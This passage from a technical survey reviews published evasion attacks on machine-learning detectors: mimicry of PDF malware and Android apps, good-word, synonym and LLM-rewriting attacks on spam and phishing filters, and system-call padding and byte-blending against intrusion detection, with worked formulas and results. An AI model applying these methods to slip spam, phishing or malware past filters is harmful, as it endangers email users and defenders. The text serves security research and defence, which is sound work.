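At least three-quarters of the altered files scored below 50% in every case except mimicry by an attacker who knew only the features. The number that would have evaded PDFrate in practice depends on the threshold its users choose.

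Knowing the features helped the attacker most. An attacker who knew only the features had to train the substitute on other PDF files. That substitute labelled just 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, but attacks computed against it still brought the median score down to 34%. The attacker could overestimate an attack's success, though. A copy of the classifier trained on the attacker's files gave the mimicry files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them 37%.

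The comparison is weak evidence about how perturbation and replacement differ, because neither attack had to keep its changes small and both made large changes to many features. The gradient attack changed a set of 45 features in almost every file, choosing their values by following the substitute's score. The mimicry attack copied values from a benign file.

### Side effects in the finished files

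Building real files also showed how far an attacker's plan can differ from the result. One of the files that Šrndić and Laskov altered with the gradient attack had these values:

| Feature | Original file | Planned | Finished file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonts | 0 | 86 | 86 |
| Pages | 0 | 29 | 29 |
| JavaScript markers | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Markers that close an object | 11 | 918 | 465 |
| Length of author's name | 0 | 0 | 11 |
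| File size in bytes | 2,726 | −426,760 | 26,782 |

The attack could give the file the fonts and pages of an ordinary document, but it could not remove the JavaScript markers because the software only added content. The plan also required an author's name that had no characters yet contained 11 letters, digits and other characters, and it required a negative file size, which is impossible. The attacks changed almost as many features through side effects as they did directly.

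Šrndić and Laskov repeated the attack that Smutz and Stavrou had simulated, using the ten most important features. It reduced accuracy slightly more than in the original study when applied to feature vectors, but it was ineffective on working files. They could change only five of the ten features in those files, and changing more than one or two caused too many unintended changes elsewhere. The estimate that 45% of malicious files would get through is therefore better evidence of the classifier's reliance on a few features than of a practical threat. Mimicry was much more effective in working files, partly because it made many changes at once and did not depend on getting each one exactly right.

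Šrndić and Laskov also tested training on altered files as a defense. Like Smutz and Stavrou, they found that it worked against the attack that uses random benign values. But a classifier trained against that attack had an accuracy below 10% on the mimicry files, even though mimicry also replaces values with benign ones. Training on mimicry files restored the accuracy.

An adversarial-example detector that checked the whole file could probably have caught all of these attacks. Šrndić and Laskov write that their changes are "trivial to detect if one knows what to look for". They believe an attacker could hide the changes by rewriting existing content, but this would be harder and might break the exploit.

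The software only set features to values within the range that the researchers had seen in their collection of PDF files, so a detector that checked whether each feature lay in its normal range would have found fewer abnormal values. Changing one feature could still push another out of its range as a side effect.

### Starting from a benign file

Mimicry usually leaves some suspicious features in place, like the three JavaScript markers above, because it is hard to remove content from a malicious file. Reverse mimicry avoids much of this problem by starting from a benign file. Šrndić and Laskov report that Maiorca, Corona and Giacinto (2013) injected malicious content into a benign PDF file in *Looking at the Bag Is Not Enough to Find the Bomb*, and that the attack worked against PDFrate in a small-scale experiment.

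Starting from a benign file does not guarantee that an attack will evade the classifier. Smutz and Stavrou found that some malicious files in their data contained a lot of ordinary content. They thought the attackers had either built the malware from a benign document or added the content to avoid detection. PDFrate's classifier could still label such files correctly. Presumably, the attack evades it only if the payload changes few of the features the classifier relies on.

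An adversarial-example detector that measures distance from benign data would also struggle with reverse mimicry. One that looked for the payload's features in documents that usually lack them would have a better chance.

Android apps allow a similar attack. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that their method for moving benign code into malware could also move malicious code into a benign app. They did not test this because it would require a dataset with the malicious lines of code marked.

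### Android apps and yes/no features

Drebin is a widely studied classifier that records which permissions, API calls, network addresses and similar items an Android app contains. Each feature is either present or absent, so any change to a feature replaces its value with the opposite one.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, simulated attacks on Drebin with 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. They kept the 10,000 most informative features out of more than a million. Drebin's score is linear,

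*f*(*x*) = *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *b*

where each *wₖ* is the weight of a feature and *b* is a constant. An app counts as malicious if its score is zero or more. Adding an item with a negative weight lowers the score by the size of that weight, and so does removing an item with a positive weight. The most that an attacker can gain from *K* changes is therefore the sum of the *K* largest weights, ignoring their signs.

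A classifier with a few very large weights is easy to fool. Demontis and colleagues designed Sec-SVM, a version that limits the size of every weight and so spreads the decision over more features. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard classifier and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Suppose a malicious app scores 2.8 on both. Two changes could fool the standard classifier, while Sec-SVM would require at least six.

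In the simulation, an attacker who knew the exact weights changed the most useful features first. At a threshold that mislabelled 1% of benign apps, the standard classifier's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, and Sec-SVM's after fifteen. On unaltered apps, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the standard classifier.

Demontis and colleagues connect this result to an earlier proof by H. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor that training a standard support vector machine is equivalent to preparing it for worst-case noise with a limited L2 norm. Such noise tends to change every feature slightly. Noise with a limited L1 norm is closer to an attack that changes a few features a lot. Preparing for it means penalizing the largest weight, and Sec-SVM's limit has much the same effect. Drebin's standard training therefore prepares it for slight changes, which its yes/no features do not allow.

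Large changes to an app's code can have little effect on detection if they do not target the right features. Demontis and colleagues also tested about 1,500 malicious apps processed with DexGuard, a commercial program that disguises code to prevent copying and reverse engineering. DexGuard can rename parts of an app and encrypt its text and much of its code. The detection rate never fell below 90% at the same 1% false positive rate, even though these changes were far more extensive than adding two items.

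### Making malicious apps resemble benign ones

Demontis and colleagues also simulated mimicry by an attacker who knows Drebin's features and has a collection of apps, but does not know the classifier's weights. The attacker estimates a weight for each feature from how common it is:

*ŵₖ* = (share of malicious apps with feature *k*) − (share of benign apps with feature *k*)

For example, a permission requested by 5% of malicious apps and 30% of benign apps has an estimated weight of −0.25, so the attacker adds it. An API call found in 60% of malicious apps and 20% of benign apps has an estimated weight of 0.40, so the attacker removes it if possible. The attacker starts with the features whose weights are furthest from zero.

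Mimicry reduced the detection rate less per change than the attack with known weights. But after many changes, the malicious apps were more similar to benign ones. Demontis and colleagues conclude that no machine-learning method could then separate them with satisfactory accuracy, and that the weakness lies in the choice of features rather than in the classifier.

An adversarial-example detector that reads the same features would face a similar limit, even if the altered vectors did not match benign ones exactly. Any such detector flags some set *R* of feature vectors. Let *t* be the largest difference between the share of altered apps and the share of benign apps that fall in any one set of vectors. Then

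share of altered apps flagged ≤ share of benign apps flagged + *t*

If *t* is 0.05 and the detector flags 1% of benign apps, it can flag at most 6% of altered malicious apps. If *t* is close to zero, only new features, such as a record of what the app does when it runs, could help the detector tell them apart.

However, Demontis and colleagues' evidence does not establish that *t* was close to zero. They sorted the features into eight groups, such as permissions and network addresses, and compared the share of features present in each group. Two sets of apps can match on these shares and still contain very different combinations of features.

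This mimicry attack is likely to produce unusual combinations because it adds the same popular features to every app. Suppose each of 20 such features appears in 60% of benign apps, independently of the others. Only about 4 benign apps in 100,000 would have all 20, but every altered app would. Real features often occur together, so the true number would be higher, but a detector that checks combinations might still find the altered apps easily.

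The attack with known weights left an even more obvious pattern. Against the standard classifier, it added the same permission to about 66% of the malicious apps, averaged over attacks of different sizes. Only 0.05% of malware normally requests this permission, so an adversarial-example detector trained on a few of the modified apps could learn to use it as a signal.

Demontis and colleagues tested both attacks on feature vectors, without building apps. The attacker could add any feature and, in some tests, also remove features that come from the app's code, but could never remove permissions, since the app needs them. They warn that changing many features in a real app may be very difficult, because Android checks an app's code as it runs and one mistake can make the app stop working.

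### Transplanting benign code

Pierazzi and colleagues did build apps. Their software copied pieces of code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. Each piece contained a feature that Drebin associates with benign apps, together with the other code which that feature needs. They designed the attack to meet the four requirements they had set out for attacks on real objects:

- **Available changes:** the software only added code, to avoid damaging the malicious part.
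- **Behaviour:** the added code never ran, so the app should behave as before.
- **Plausibility:** nearly all of the added code came from real apps, and the altered app had to install and start on an emulated phone.
- **Preprocessing:** the attack had to survive tools that remove unused code.

They also rejected any piece that would add more than one permission, or a permission that Android classifies as dangerous.

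Copying whole pieces of code has unavoidable side effects. Suppose a piece contains a wanted feature with a weight of −0.9 and also needs an API call with a weight of +0.3. Adding it to a malicious app that has neither lowers the score by 0.6, but adding it to one that already has the wanted feature and lacks the API call raises the score by 0.3. After discarding pieces whose side effects outweighed their benefit, the software therefore calculated what each remaining piece would contribute to the particular app and started with the most useful ones.

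Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that an attack on a real object can succeed only if some allowed change to its feature vector would fool the classifier. If such a change exists and the attacker can make a real object to match every allowed vector, success is certain. That second condition is realistic for images but usually not for software.

The experiment used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and assumed an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Before any alteration, Drebin detected 5,330 of them (90%), while Sec-SVM, the more robust classifier, detected 4,108 (69%) and missed the other 1,844.

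The attack then fooled both classifiers with every app the software produced. Most apps took less than 100 seconds to alter, and none took more than about 33 minutes. The 100% success rate excludes apps for which the software failed with an error. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in a program analysis tool rather than to a limit of the method. The brief test on an emulated phone showed that the apps installed and started, but did not check everything they could do.

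Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, as Demontis and colleagues had intended. But one piece of code can add many features at once, so the extra changes did not require much more work or make the apps look very different. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore argue that counting changed features overestimates how much protection Sec-SVM provides. They point to a possible defence, classifiers whose malware score can never fall when an attacker adds features, but note that these have produced many false positives.

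They also compared overall statistics of the altered apps with those of benign apps. The altered apps tended to have higher values, especially those made to fool Sec-SVM. But the vast majority still fell within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps, so a detector checking each statistic separately would have missed most of the altered apps.

Combinations of features might have revealed more, because an altered app may contain code from several unrelated benign apps along with the malicious code, and few real apps are likely to have such a mixture. The software also chose from a fixed store of at most 2,500 pieces of code, so apps altered by the same attacker would often share code. That could help a test that examines apps in batches, like the one Grosse and colleagues used to detect groups of 50 altered Android apps. Pierazzi and colleagues ran neither kind of test, and an attacker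 who knew about one could choose pieces of code that lower the test's score as well as the classifier's.

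## Replacement attacks on spam and phishing filters

Spammers have more freedom than the malware authors in those experiments because changing a word cannot make an email crash. The message only has to keep its link or payment details and still persuade the reader. Many filters also judge a message largely by its words, which the spammer chooses.

### A three-word calculation

A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word appears in past spam and in past legitimate mail. It then calculates the odds that a new message is spam:

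odds = P(spam)/P(legitimate) × P(*w₁*|spam)/P(*w₁*|legitimate) × P(*w₂*|spam)/P(*w₂*|legitimate) × …

The first fraction compares how common the two kinds of mail are overall. Each later fraction compares how often one of the message's words appears in the two kinds. Multiplying the fractions treats the words as independent, and the method is called naive Bayes because of this simplification.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first fraction is 1. "Loan" appears in 8% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, a factor of 8. "Free" appears in 20% and 5%, a factor of 4, and "click" in 10% and 5%, a factor of 2. If the filter ignores absent words, a message with all three words has spam odds of 64 to 1, or a spam probability of 0.985. The filter labels a message spam if the odds exceed 10 to 1.

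| Change | Words | Calculation | Odds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | loan, free, click | 8 × 4 × 2 | 64 | spam |
| Add good words | loan, free, click, meeting, attached | 8 × 4 × 2 × ¼ × ¼ | 4 | legitimate |
| Misspell a bad word | l0an, free, click | 1 × 4 × 2 | 8 | legitimate |
| Substitute words | credit, complimentary, click | 1.5 × 1 × 2 | 3 | legitimate |

"Meeting" and "attached" are each four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. "L0an" does not appear in the filter's training data, so it is not evidence for either class. "Credit" is slightly more common in spam, and "complimentary" is equally common in both.

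All three changes replace yes/no values. Adding good words turns features on and leaves the suspicious ones alone, while substitution turns some off and others on. Misspelling turns off the real word's feature, but this may not work for long. If "l0an" later appears in 3.2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, its factor becomes 32 and the odds of spam rise to 256, four times those of the correctly spelled message.

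### Adding good words

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get a message past a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters add up word weights, but they learn those weights differently. Each mislabelled 10% of legitimate mail as spam. That rate is high, but Lowd and Meek attribute some of it to users' labelling errors. The filters were more vulnerable when the rate was set to 5%.

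The table shows how many words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common in English | 898 | 845 |
| Common in English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| Found with about 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Found with about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The first two rows give the best result among several word lists. An attacker who could not test the lists would not know which to use, and the best list for one filter in the second row was the worst for the other. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages with them.

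The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes before any attack, but it relied more on individual words. Its most useful good word supplied 63% of the change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Drebin's standard classifier was also vulnerable because it had a few very large weights.

Lowd and Meek then simulated a spammer who added up to 100 words to each message. The naive Bayes filter blocked 63 to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked almost none. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. But the test messages used the same word lists as the retraining messages, so this result depends on the operator retraining the filter before spammers find new words.

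A block of unrelated words is also easy to notice. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues (2007), in *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, mention an existing algorithm that detects such additions. But Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer can hide good words in ordinary paragraphs copied from the internet.

### Substituting words

Karlberger and colleagues replaced the suspicious words instead. They calculated a spam probability for each word:

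*P* = (*s*/*S*) / (*s*/*S* + *h*/*H*)

Here *s* of the *S* spam messages and *h* of the *H* legitimate messages contain the word. For "loan" in the example above, *P* is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.01) = 0.89. It is 0.80 for "free" and 0.67 for "click". With a cutoff of 60%, their software would look for synonyms for all three words. With a cutoff of 80%, it would do so only for "loan".

The attacker does not need the target's own word counts if other filters score words similarly. Karlberger and colleagues trained their own copy of SpamAssassin, a free and widely used filter, and took their probabilities from it. They also found that spam vocabulary changed slowly. On average, about 80 of the 100 most common words in one month's spam were among the top 100 in another month of the same year.

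They tested 100 spam messages from May 2007, after removing all headers except the subject line. These are the numbers that each filter missed:

| Filter | Original | Synonyms | Synonyms and altered letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSPAM | 25 | 53 | 56 |
| SpamAssassin | 25 | 31 | 32 |
| Gmail | 15 | 23 | 23 |

Substitution worked best on DSPAM, which relied most on its Bayesian calculation. SpamAssassin also checks links against lists of known spam sites, and a single link could add more than 10 points to a message's score when 5 were enough to label it spam. SpamAssassin's Bayesian part was easier to influence, and the share of messages that it gave its highest spam score fell from 30% to 2%.

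At the 60% cutoff, the software tried to replace an average of 36 words per message but found no synonym for 23% of them. Brand names are particularly hard to replace. Some replacements were also wrong, such as "weight passing results" for "weight loss results". The software could produce an average of 992 variations of each message, so a spammer could have a person choose the best ones.

### Rewriting whole messages

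A language model can replace entire sentences and usually keeps the result readable. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails* (Josten and Weis, 2024) compares this with replacing individual words.

The researchers sent old spam to SpamAssassin in two versions, one with nearly all its original headers and one with only basic fields such as the sender, date and subject. They attacked only the messages the filter caught. For the word attack, they compiled a list of more than 750 "spam-like" words and had GPT-4 Turbo suggest an alternative for each. For the rewriting attack, they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to make the text less aggressive and less like spam while preserving the links.

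| Result | Original headers | Headers stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Missed before any change | 904 of 2,361 (38.3%) | 1,902 of 2,091 (91%) |
| Caught, so available to attack | 1,457 | 189 |
| Got through after word replacement | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 |
| GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite | 262 of 1,401 | 44 of 181 |
| Got through after rewriting | 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) | 101 of 137 (73.7%) |

The rewriting percentages exclude the refused messages. If all 189 messages in the stripped set count, rewriting got 53% through, still far more than none.

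A Bayesian filter combines evidence from the whole message, so replacing a few words may leave much of that evidence in place. Suppose a message contains ten words that each double the odds of spam, giving odds of 1,024 to 1. Replacing three of them with neutral words lowers the odds to 128 to 1, well above the example filter's limit of 10. A rewrite that neutralises all ten lowers the odds to 1 to 1.

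Josten and Weis's similarity measurements fit this explanation. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, most messages scored about 1 after word replacement, which suggests that little had changed. Rewritten messages averaged about 0.8. Josten and Weis also took their word list from a web page of words to avoid in email, while Karlberger and colleagues chose words by their spam probability and tried to replace far more of them. The failure of Josten and Weis's list is therefore only weak evidence against word substitution in general.

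The attack rewrote only the body, so any evidence in the original headers remained and limited the attack's effect. In the replacement formula, the mask *m* was zero for every header feature.

The 73.7% figure comes from an unusual test on messages that were almost 20 years old. The filter missed 91% of them once their headers were removed, even before any rewriting. The 137 rewritten messages came from the other 9% and may not be typical of spam. Josten and Weis also report that 95.8% of the stripped messages (2,003) ended up labelled legitimate, but 1,902 of these had got through without rewriting.

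SpamAssassin ran with its default settings, and the paper does not describe training its Bayesian component. Rewriting may have worked partly by removing features that trigger the filter's fixed rules. The experiment shows that this installation was easy to fool, but it is weaker evidence about Bayesian filters in general.

The attack cost about 0.17 cents per message. GPT-4o, a newer model, refused nearly 95% of the same requests.

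### Attacks on neural filters

Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, tested attacks on six neural networks. Their main results use the Enron collection of about 17,000 spam and 16,500 legitimate emails. To choose which words to attack, they gave words one at a time to an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, and recorded the spam score for each. They altered 3% of the words in the collection. The character attacks changed 30% of the characters in each chosen word.

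The table gives each filter's accuracy in percent. It covers spam and legitimate mail together, because the attacks altered both.

| Filter | Unaltered | Synonyms | Inserted characters | Unknown words | New AI-written emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 96.3 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 45.6 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 97.4 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 39.8 |
| Convolutional | 98.9 | 97.1 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 39.5 |
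| Fully connected | 98.4 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 32.2 |
| Transformer | 97.2 | 96.6 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 39.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 93.8 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 71.0 |

Replacing words with synonyms again made little difference. Hotoğlu and colleagues similarly explain that few words changed because many of the chosen words had no synonym. The "unknown words" attack replaced every chosen word with the filter's code for an unknown word. A spammer cannot send that code directly but can produce it with an invented or badly misspelled word.

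Hotoğlu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to spam getting through. If so, an accuracy of 55.4% means the LSTM missed roughly nine in ten spam messages. The LSTM was especially vulnerable because the attack used the LSTM's own scores to choose the words. When the researchers chose words by two other methods, its accuracy under the same attack was 82.5% and 86.7%.

A person would easily notice the character attacks. In one example, inserting characters at the 30% setting turned "localhost" into "loscahblhost". A spell checker might flag such messages, but it would also flag unusual names and technical terms.

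Adding a sentence typical of legitimate mail to each spam message had little effect on the accuracy of the LSTM (98.4%) or the transformer (96.3%), but the fully connected network's accuracy fell to 91.2%. Adding a spam sentence to legitimate mail lowered accuracy much more, to 56.0% for the transformer. This attack causes false positives and doesn't help spam get through. The published figures for the other three filters are less reliable because they contain duplicated values.

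In another test, GPT-3.5 wrote 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails from scratch instead of altering existing messages. Five of the filters did worse than chance, each mislabelling almost all of one class. They had been trained on much older mail, so the results probably reflect how different the new emails were as well as any disguise. Only DistilBERT, which had learned from a large body of general text before training on spam, did better than chance.

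### Rephrased phishing emails

In *Next-Generation Phishing*, Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested filters in real use, including Gmail and Proofpoint, a commercial email security product. They had GPT-4o rephrase phishing emails without changing the sender. In one version they gave the model only instructions, and in the other they added three examples of successful rewording. The rephrased emails avoided urgent language but asked for the same information as the originals.

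The table shows how many phishing emails each system missed. The two language models at the bottom were tested on 400 phishing emails, and the other systems on 600.

| System | Phishing emails tested | Missed: original | Missed: rephrased from instructions | Missed: rephrased with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 600 | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 600 | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 600 | 24 | 55 | 135 |
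| Naive Bayes | 600 | 33 | 82 | 182 |
| GPT-4 | 400 | 5 | 31 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 400 | 11 | 58 | 124 |

Gmail missed about ten times as many phishing emails after the more effective rephrasing, but it still caught about four in five. SpamAssassin missed 4% of the original emails in this test, compared with 38% in Josten and Weis's test with full headers, so miss rates depend heavily on the choice of messages and settings.

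The examples did not always help. On a second set of 400 fraud emails, Gmail missed 4 originals, 49 emails rephrased from instructions and 51 rephrased with examples. Proofpoint missed 1, 27 and 24, respectively. Removing the urgency from a scam might also make it less persuasive, but Afane and colleagues did not test whether people would fall for the rephrased emails.

Training on rephrased emails raised accuracy on such emails by 10 to 13 percentage points for the three conventional classifiers tested, and the best of them reached 94.4%.

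Newer language models may be less sensitive to wording. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, started with 3,300 emails and used a language model to make six new versions of each, varying the length and the organisations named. They had Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro label every email as phishing, spam or valid. Qwen was less accurate on the new versions than on the originals, while Gemini was as accurate or up to 2 percentage points better. The new versions preserved the intent of the originals but were not designed to evade a filter, so Gemini's result may not hold for emails that are.

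The models labelled fewer phishing emails valid when they were given the sender, links and attachment names as well as the text. The number fell from 1,190 to 882 for Qwen and from 33 to 13 for Gemini. Ordinary spam was much harder to separate from valid mail. Gemini recognised only 29% of it from the text alone, and 25% with the extra information.

### Could an adversarial-example detector catch rewriting?

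None of these email experiments included an adversarial-example detector, but such a detector could look for strange spellings, blocks of unrelated words, and unnatural phrases in the altered messages. A poor synonym can leave a phrase that almost nobody writes, such as "weight passing results".

A detector could reverse one-to-one substitutions, much as feature squeezing is meant to undo a small shift. It would replace each word with a common synonym and check whether the label changes. In the three-word example, turning "credit" back into "loan" and "complimentary" into "free" restores the odds of 64 to 1, and the label changes from legitimate to spam. This test would also flag a real bank's message if its wording were close to the boundary. It would be less effective against a full rewrite, in which many of the new words have no counterpart in the original.

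Filters that check whether a message resembles legitimate mail are vulnerable to mimicry. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) compares the wording of phishing emails with that of legitimate ones. Phishing emails written by language models were more similar to legitimate mail than older phishing emails were, so such a filter would have fewer differences to detect.

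A detector of machine-written text instead checks for signs that a language model wrote the message. This might catch rewritten spam, but many legitimate senders also use language models. Suppose the detector flags 90% of machine-written emails and no others. If language models write 30% of legitimate mail, it would flag 27% of all legitimate mail. A spam filter could use the result as one signal among several, but blocking messages on that basis alone would be impractical.

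### Accounts with features that are costly to change

Rewriting had a limited effect because the attacks did not change headers or links. The same problem applies to social media spam, where an account owner can rewrite a post in seconds but cannot easily acquire years of account history.

Liu, Yang and Hu (2018), in *Adversarial Detection with Model Interpretation*, gave each feature of an account its own cost of change. They estimated the costs from spammers whom the classifier was least sure about, on the assumption that these had already altered their behaviour to avoid detection. The cost of changing feature *k* by one unit is

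*eₖ* = 1 / |*bₖ* − *sₖ*|

where *bₖ* is the feature's average among these borderline spammers and *sₖ* is its average among the other spammers. If the borderline spammers have not moved towards ordinary users on that feature, the cost is infinite. The attacker seeks the lowest malicious score within a budget ζ:

Σ *eₖ*|*x∗ₖ* − *xₖ*| ≤ ζ

Suppose the average rate at which accounts follow others is 0.10 among most spammers, 0.03 among borderline spammers and 0.02 among ordinary users. The cost per unit of change is 1/(0.10 − 0.03), or about 14, so a budget of 0.4 allows a change of 0.028. If the averages for number of followers are 0.002, 0.004 and 0.010, the cost is 500 per unit and the same budget allows a change of only 0.0008.

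This method uses behaviour to infer how much effort or money it takes to change a feature, but measures neither directly. Borderline spammers might follow fewer accounts because they run a different kind of scam, in which case the formula would wrongly treat that feature as easy to change.

Liu, Yang and Hu tested the method on 41,499 Twitter users with 28 features and 16,941 Yelp reviewers with 16 features. On Twitter, nearly all attacks by their most effective method changed one feature, how quickly the number of users an account followed changed. Borderline spammers had already closed about 85% of the gap with ordinary users on this feature, and the classifiers relied on it heavily. On Yelp, the attacks changed a wider range of features, such as how many reviews an account posted and how quickly.

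They then added simulated attacks to the training data. Classifiers trained on attacks in which the features to change were chosen without regard to cost caught an average of 43% of the most effective cost-aware attacks on Twitter and 69% on Yelp. Training on the cost-aware attacks instead raised those rates to 79% and 85%. The attacks started from spammers that the classifier already labeled with low confidence and changed only feature values, so real accounts might be harder to disguise.

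*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared text with account information on 2,432 Twitter accounts. One classifier used 12 features of the account's description and a sample post, and had an area under the curve of 84.2%. Rewriting the posts so that their links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters resembled those of human users reduced this to 78.5%. Moving the feature values directly towards those of human users reduced it to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Katyal describes the second attack as an upper bound on what a very capable language model could do.

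A classifier that used only account information scored 97.7% before any attack, and neither attack affected it because both changed only the text. Katyal chose 24 account features that should be hard to manipulate, but 13 of them describe the account's names or how complete its profile is. A bot operator can choose most of those when creating the account. One of the 13 is the verified badge, which account owners can now buy. In the data, 46% of the human accounts had the badge, compared with only about 1% of the bots.

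## Replacement attacks on intrusion detection

Intrusion detection systems monitor either what programs do on one machine (host-based) or the traffic between machines (network-based). Many use anomaly detection, which learns from normal activity alone. It scores each new observation by how far it is from normal activity and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Anomaly detection can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but attackers know what to imitate to evade it. If an attack reproduces normal values, its distance from normal traffic is close to zero, and the system has no basis for flagging it. Density-based adversarial-example detectors share this weakness.

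### System calls that look normal

Programs make system calls to ask the operating system to open a file, send data or start another program. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) studied pH, a system that monitors the order of these calls. During training, pH records which runs of six consecutive calls a program normally makes. Afterwards, it counts the unfamiliar runs among the last 128 calls and delays each call by 2^*m* time units, where *m* is the count, so ten unfamiliar runs delay each call by 1,024 units.

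An attacker can avoid detection by inserting calls that have no effect. Suppose a simple system stores the runs of two calls found in normal activity: open–read, read–write and write–close. An attack that needs to open, write and close a file contains the unfamiliar run open–write. If the attacker inserts a read that has no effect, the sequence becomes open, read, write, close, and every run is normal.

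Wagner and Soto found that attackers could turn nearly every system call into harmless padding, usually by giving it an invalid argument so that it fails. Like almost all intrusion detection systems at the time, pH ignored both the arguments and whether the call succeeded.

They then expressed the attacker's problem mathematically. Let *A* be the set of call sequences that raise no alarm, and *M* the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal, including every padded version. A mimicry attack exists exactly when *A* ∩ *M* is not empty. Their software could search for a sequence in both sets in less than a second.

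Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file server that handled hundreds of large downloads over two days, and chose a published attack that pH detected. Their first search found no undetectable version, because three of the attack's calls always caused a mismatch. They removed those calls and gave the attack a different harmful action. The next search found a sequence of about 135 calls, eight of which carried out the attack. The sequence contained no unfamiliar runs, so lowering pH's alarm threshold would not have helped.

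They checked this sequence with stide, a related program that is stricter than pH, but did not build a working attack or run one against pH. They also assumed that the attacker could take control of the server without making unusual calls and could predict most of pH's database. The experiment covered one attack on one program, which they considered enough to show that a risk existed but not how large it was. The failed first search also showed that no amount of padding could hide the original attack.

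### Packets with normal byte frequencies

Fogla, Sharif and colleagues (2006), in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, applied the same idea to network traffic. Their target was PAYL, which learns how often each byte value appears in normal packets of a given length. Its anomaly score for a packet *P* is

score(*P*) = Σ |*f̂*(*xᵢ*) − *f*(*xᵢ*)| / (*σ*(*xᵢ*) + *α*)

where *f̂*(*xᵢ*) is the share of the packet's bytes that have the value *xᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the average share in normal traffic, and *σ*(*xᵢ*) is how much that share normally varies. The constant *α* prevents division by zero. The paper prints the formula without absolute values, but excesses and shortfalls would then cancel out.

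The attack replaces each byte of the malicious code with one that is common in normal traffic, then pads the packet with the bytes that are still too rare in it. A short routine in the packet reverses the substitution on arrival.

In the paper's own small example, normal traffic contains only the bytes a, b and c, in shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The attack has eight bytes, four of them p and four q. The attacker replaces every p with b, and replaces q with a half the time and with c the other half. This gives two a's, four b's and two c's. The only overused byte is b, whose share is 0.5 instead of 0.4, a ratio *δ* of 1.25. The number of bytes to add for each value is

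*λᵢ* = *L*(*δf*(*xᵢ*) − *f̂*(*xᵢ*))

where *L* is the length before padding. For a and c this is 8 × (1.25 × 0.3 − 0.25) = 1, and for b it is zero. The table adds scores, with *σ* + *α* set to 0.1 for every byte.

| Stage | a | b | c | p and q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| After substitution | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After padding | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

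Every original byte has changed, and the score has fallen to the lowest possible value.

Fogla and colleagues tested the method on 15 days of web traffic to their university department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, about 4.4 million packets, and gave the attacker the last day's traffic. The attacker needed only 8 to 40 packets of a given length to learn a usable profile. The malicious code was 558 bytes long, and the attacker could spread it over several packets.

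PAYL could easily catch attacks from an existing tool that padded them without substituting bytes. For single bytes, thresholds between 355 and 872, depending on packet length, would have caught all of these attacks. Even much lower thresholds, between 79 and 144, would have mislabelled only 1% of normal packets.

The new method evaded PAYL even at much lower thresholds. The table shows the fewest packets it needed to evade the ordinary version of PAYL and a version that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes.

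| Packet length (bytes) | Single bytes, 10% false positives | Single bytes, 1% | Single bytes, 0.1% | Pairs, 10% | Pairs, 1% | Pairs, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 730 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,460 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold forced the attacker to send more packets but did not stop the attack. Counting byte pairs helped little, because an approximate match was good enough for the attacker. Matching the pairs exactly with a one-to-one substitution is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Normal packets also scored higher when PAYL counted pairs, so its thresholds had to be higher.

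The altered packets still contained code that had to run on the target. Fogla and colleagues expected that systems that look for executable code could detect them, although such systems need more computing time. Replacement worked against PAYL because byte frequencies describe little of what a packet contains.

### Which flow features an attacker can change

Many newer classifiers use statistics about whole flows instead of bytes. An attacker can set some of these statistics directly, while others are calculated from those.

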